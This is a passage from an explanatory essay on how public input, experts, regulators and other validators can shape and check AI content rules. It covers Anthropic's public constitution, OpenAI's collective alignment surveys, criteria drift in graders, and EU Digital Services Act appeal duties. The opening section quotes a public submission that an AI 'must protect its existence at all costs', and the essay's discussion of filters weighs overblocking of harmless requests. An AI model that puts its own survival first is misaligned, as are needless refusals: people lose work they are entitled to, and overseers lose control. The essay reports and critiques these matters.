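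He and colleagues criticise the project because some principles, such as choosing the "most acceptable" response, were too vague to follow, and others conflicted. Participants proposed both that AI should accept people of all races and sexual orientations and that developers should not train it on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Some submissions, such as "The AI must protect its existence at all costs", seemed unserious or harmful. These proposals are weak evidence against the finished constitution, since any open process attracts odd proposals and the statement about diversity failed for lack of support. But the final principles included being as helpful to the user as possible, which often conflicts with safety rules. The process also had no reliable way to tell a bad-faith proposal from an unpopular but sincere one.

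Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of stereotype and did equally well on language and mathematics. Neither result shows whether it followed the public's principles, which the team had no direct way to measure. The team also trained both models on the same prompts and later said this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those prompts.

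Anthropic did not hand over the drafting permanently. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in January 2026 it published a 79-page constitution for Claude, which the company says describes "Anthropic's intentions".

### Judging answers instead of rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used examples instead of principles to survey about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers per prompt for between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80 per cent of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

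The 80 per cent figure measures people's agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, not with the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The model might therefore have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec, and OpenAI could have checked this by running the model without it.

OpenAI used researchers and models to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. The company did not show participants the final wording, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognised it as their own view.

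In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 criteria that participants had written themselves for good answers to 986 prompts. Many of these conflicted. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the Islamic context. Language models, with some human review, reduced the list for each prompt to at most four compatible criteria, and both of these were dropped.

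In a test with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time. The shortened lists matched the crowd's combined ranking on 76 per cent of comparisons. The lists therefore describe the average opinion much better than any one person's, and a user in the minority can't tell from them that anyone shared their view.

Google DeepMind has tried using AI agents to represent people in discussions of AI policy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. They could join a discussion with four AI agents, send an agent to speak for them, or give their views to a single model that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent came second, and closed 68 per cent of the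 gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion.

Agents also create new ways to gain influence unfairly. In 5,947 discussions held on behalf of simulated people, an agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes when it was told to write more or cooperate less. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. A public consultation run this way could favour people who write better instructions or choose a better model.

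In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents drafted policies in prose. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers therefore switched to budgets, which force a choice between priorities. Real people may be harder to please, but they too may accept a sentence such as "protect users from harm" without agreeing about what it forbids.

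### Standards that change as people see examples

Even one person's approval of a list of rules can be unreliable, because people revise their standards once they start applying them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They watched nine professionals who build products with language models use a tool that suggested criteria for grading a model's output and then wrote automatic checks. The model's task was to extract the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

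Shankar and colleagues saw participants' criteria drift as they added new ones for new types of bad answer and reinterpreted those they already had. Two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they accepted those in which most items were proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

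This supports Hart's point that people often have no settled aim about a case until it arises, and grading is part of how they settle it. But the study was small, and sorting names in tweets is very different from judging chemistry questions. In the DeepMind experiment, participants also changed their views on policy during the process, and more so when they joined the discussion themselves. That is consistent with drift, although the experiment measured opinions about budgets, not the grading of answers.

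Reviewers' standards can drift because they are learning, but also because they gradually come to accept whatever the model produces. The two people who relaxed their rule about proper nouns did so after seeing the model's answers. If experts reviewing a weapons filter relaxed their standard in the same way, they might approve answers they would have rejected on the first day. One participant had the opposite problem and twice marked an acceptable answer as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades.

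A company can guard against both by recording each change of standard and the reason for it, regrading the earlier examples, and then testing the revised rules on new ones. Anthropic's public constitution went through none of these steps, because participants voted on principles and never judged how a model applied them. OpenAI's participants judged answers but not the rules drawn from their judgments.

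### What each validator can judge

Checking a boundary requires several judgments: what is dangerous, what the rule's author meant, and how many harmless requests are worth blocking to stop a dangerous one. Whoever makes the last judgment also needs the standing to make it for others.

| Validator | Facts about danger | Meaning of the rule | Acceptable overblocking | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
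| Subject experts | Strong | Limited | Limited | Weak |
| Affected users and moderators | Varies | Strong in their own community | Strong on the costs to them | Partial |
| The public | Weak | Limited | Strong | Strong |
| Independent testing bodies | Strong with the right staff | Can test against a stated rule | Can measure it, not set it | Partial |
| Regulators | Depends on their staff | Strong for legal rules | Can set limits | Strong if accountable |
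| A second model | Uncertain | Can find ambiguities | Weak | None |

Subject experts are indispensable for mustard gas, because a toxicologist can tell that a nurse's question about cleaning it off skin is harmless and that an innocent-looking question about equipment may not be. But their knowledge of weapons doesn't help them judge how much inconvenience other people should accept, and experts who spend their careers preventing attacks may give too little weight to a student whose question is blocked.

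*Affected users* see mistakes that a company's tests miss, and they know what problems a block caused them. The main objection is that they have an interest in a looser filter, while the possible victims of an attack may never use the product. Attackers are also users, and can complain about correct blocks.

*The public* includes both the people a filter inconveniences and those it protects, so it has the best claim to decide how to balance the two. But most people can't judge advanced chemistry, and the organisers of a consultation influence the result by choosing the participants, the questions and the cut-off. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) have the public set objectives and experts turn them into rules. In a case study on mental health, about 96 per cent of the public agreed with the objectives. Agreement that high may also mean the objectives left the difficult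 choices to the experts.

Independent testing bodies have no product to sell, and they can examine confidential systems and publish error rates that outsiders can compare. But they depend on companies for access and can only test against a standard that somebody has chosen. If they test only for successful attacks, as the outside testers of Anthropic's first classifiers did, they will miss overblocking.

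Regulators can force a company to disclose its errors and hear complaints, and they answer to a government that voters can hold to account. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that citizens generally prefer public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies, and safety to innovation. But these general preferences don't show that citizens support any particular boundary, such as the stricter cybersecurity filter that followed the US government's order on Claude Fable 5.

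A second model can cheaply check every decision and flag cases where a rule seems unclear. But it may share the first model's mistakes, and its approval gives people who dispute a decision no reason to accept it. It is more useful for choosing which decisions people should review than for replacing human reviewers.

### Legal duties to give reasons and hear appeals

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) gives some users a right to challenge moderation decisions. Its duties depend on the kind of service:

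| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Hosting services, which store content that users provide | Tell users why they removed or restricted their content |
| Online platforms, which also make that content public | Hear complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and cooperate with certified outside dispute bodies |
| Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them | Assess systemic risks and pay for a yearly independent audit |

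A statement of reasons must state the facts behind the decision, the law or term of service it relies on, and whether the company used automated means. If the company relies on its own terms, it must explain why the content breaks them. A classifier's score alone can't meet that requirement. A reader model can write an explanation, but the explanation may not give the real reason for the verdict.

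Platforms may use a model for the first decision, but they cannot resolve complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Outside dispute bodies cannot impose a binding settlement, and users can still go to court. Companies must also publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Small firms, with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, are generally exempt from the complaint and reporting duties, but they must still give reasons.

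These rules fit social media much better than chatbots. When Fable 5's filter blocks a biologist's question, Anthropic is declining to generate an answer, not taking down something the biologist published. The duty to give reasons probably does not cover this, and the complaint procedure applies only to online platforms. The Act gives even less protection to the author of a web page that a word list removes from training data. The author is usually not the developer's customer, the page stays online, and the developer has no duty under these provisions to tell the author that the page was excluded.
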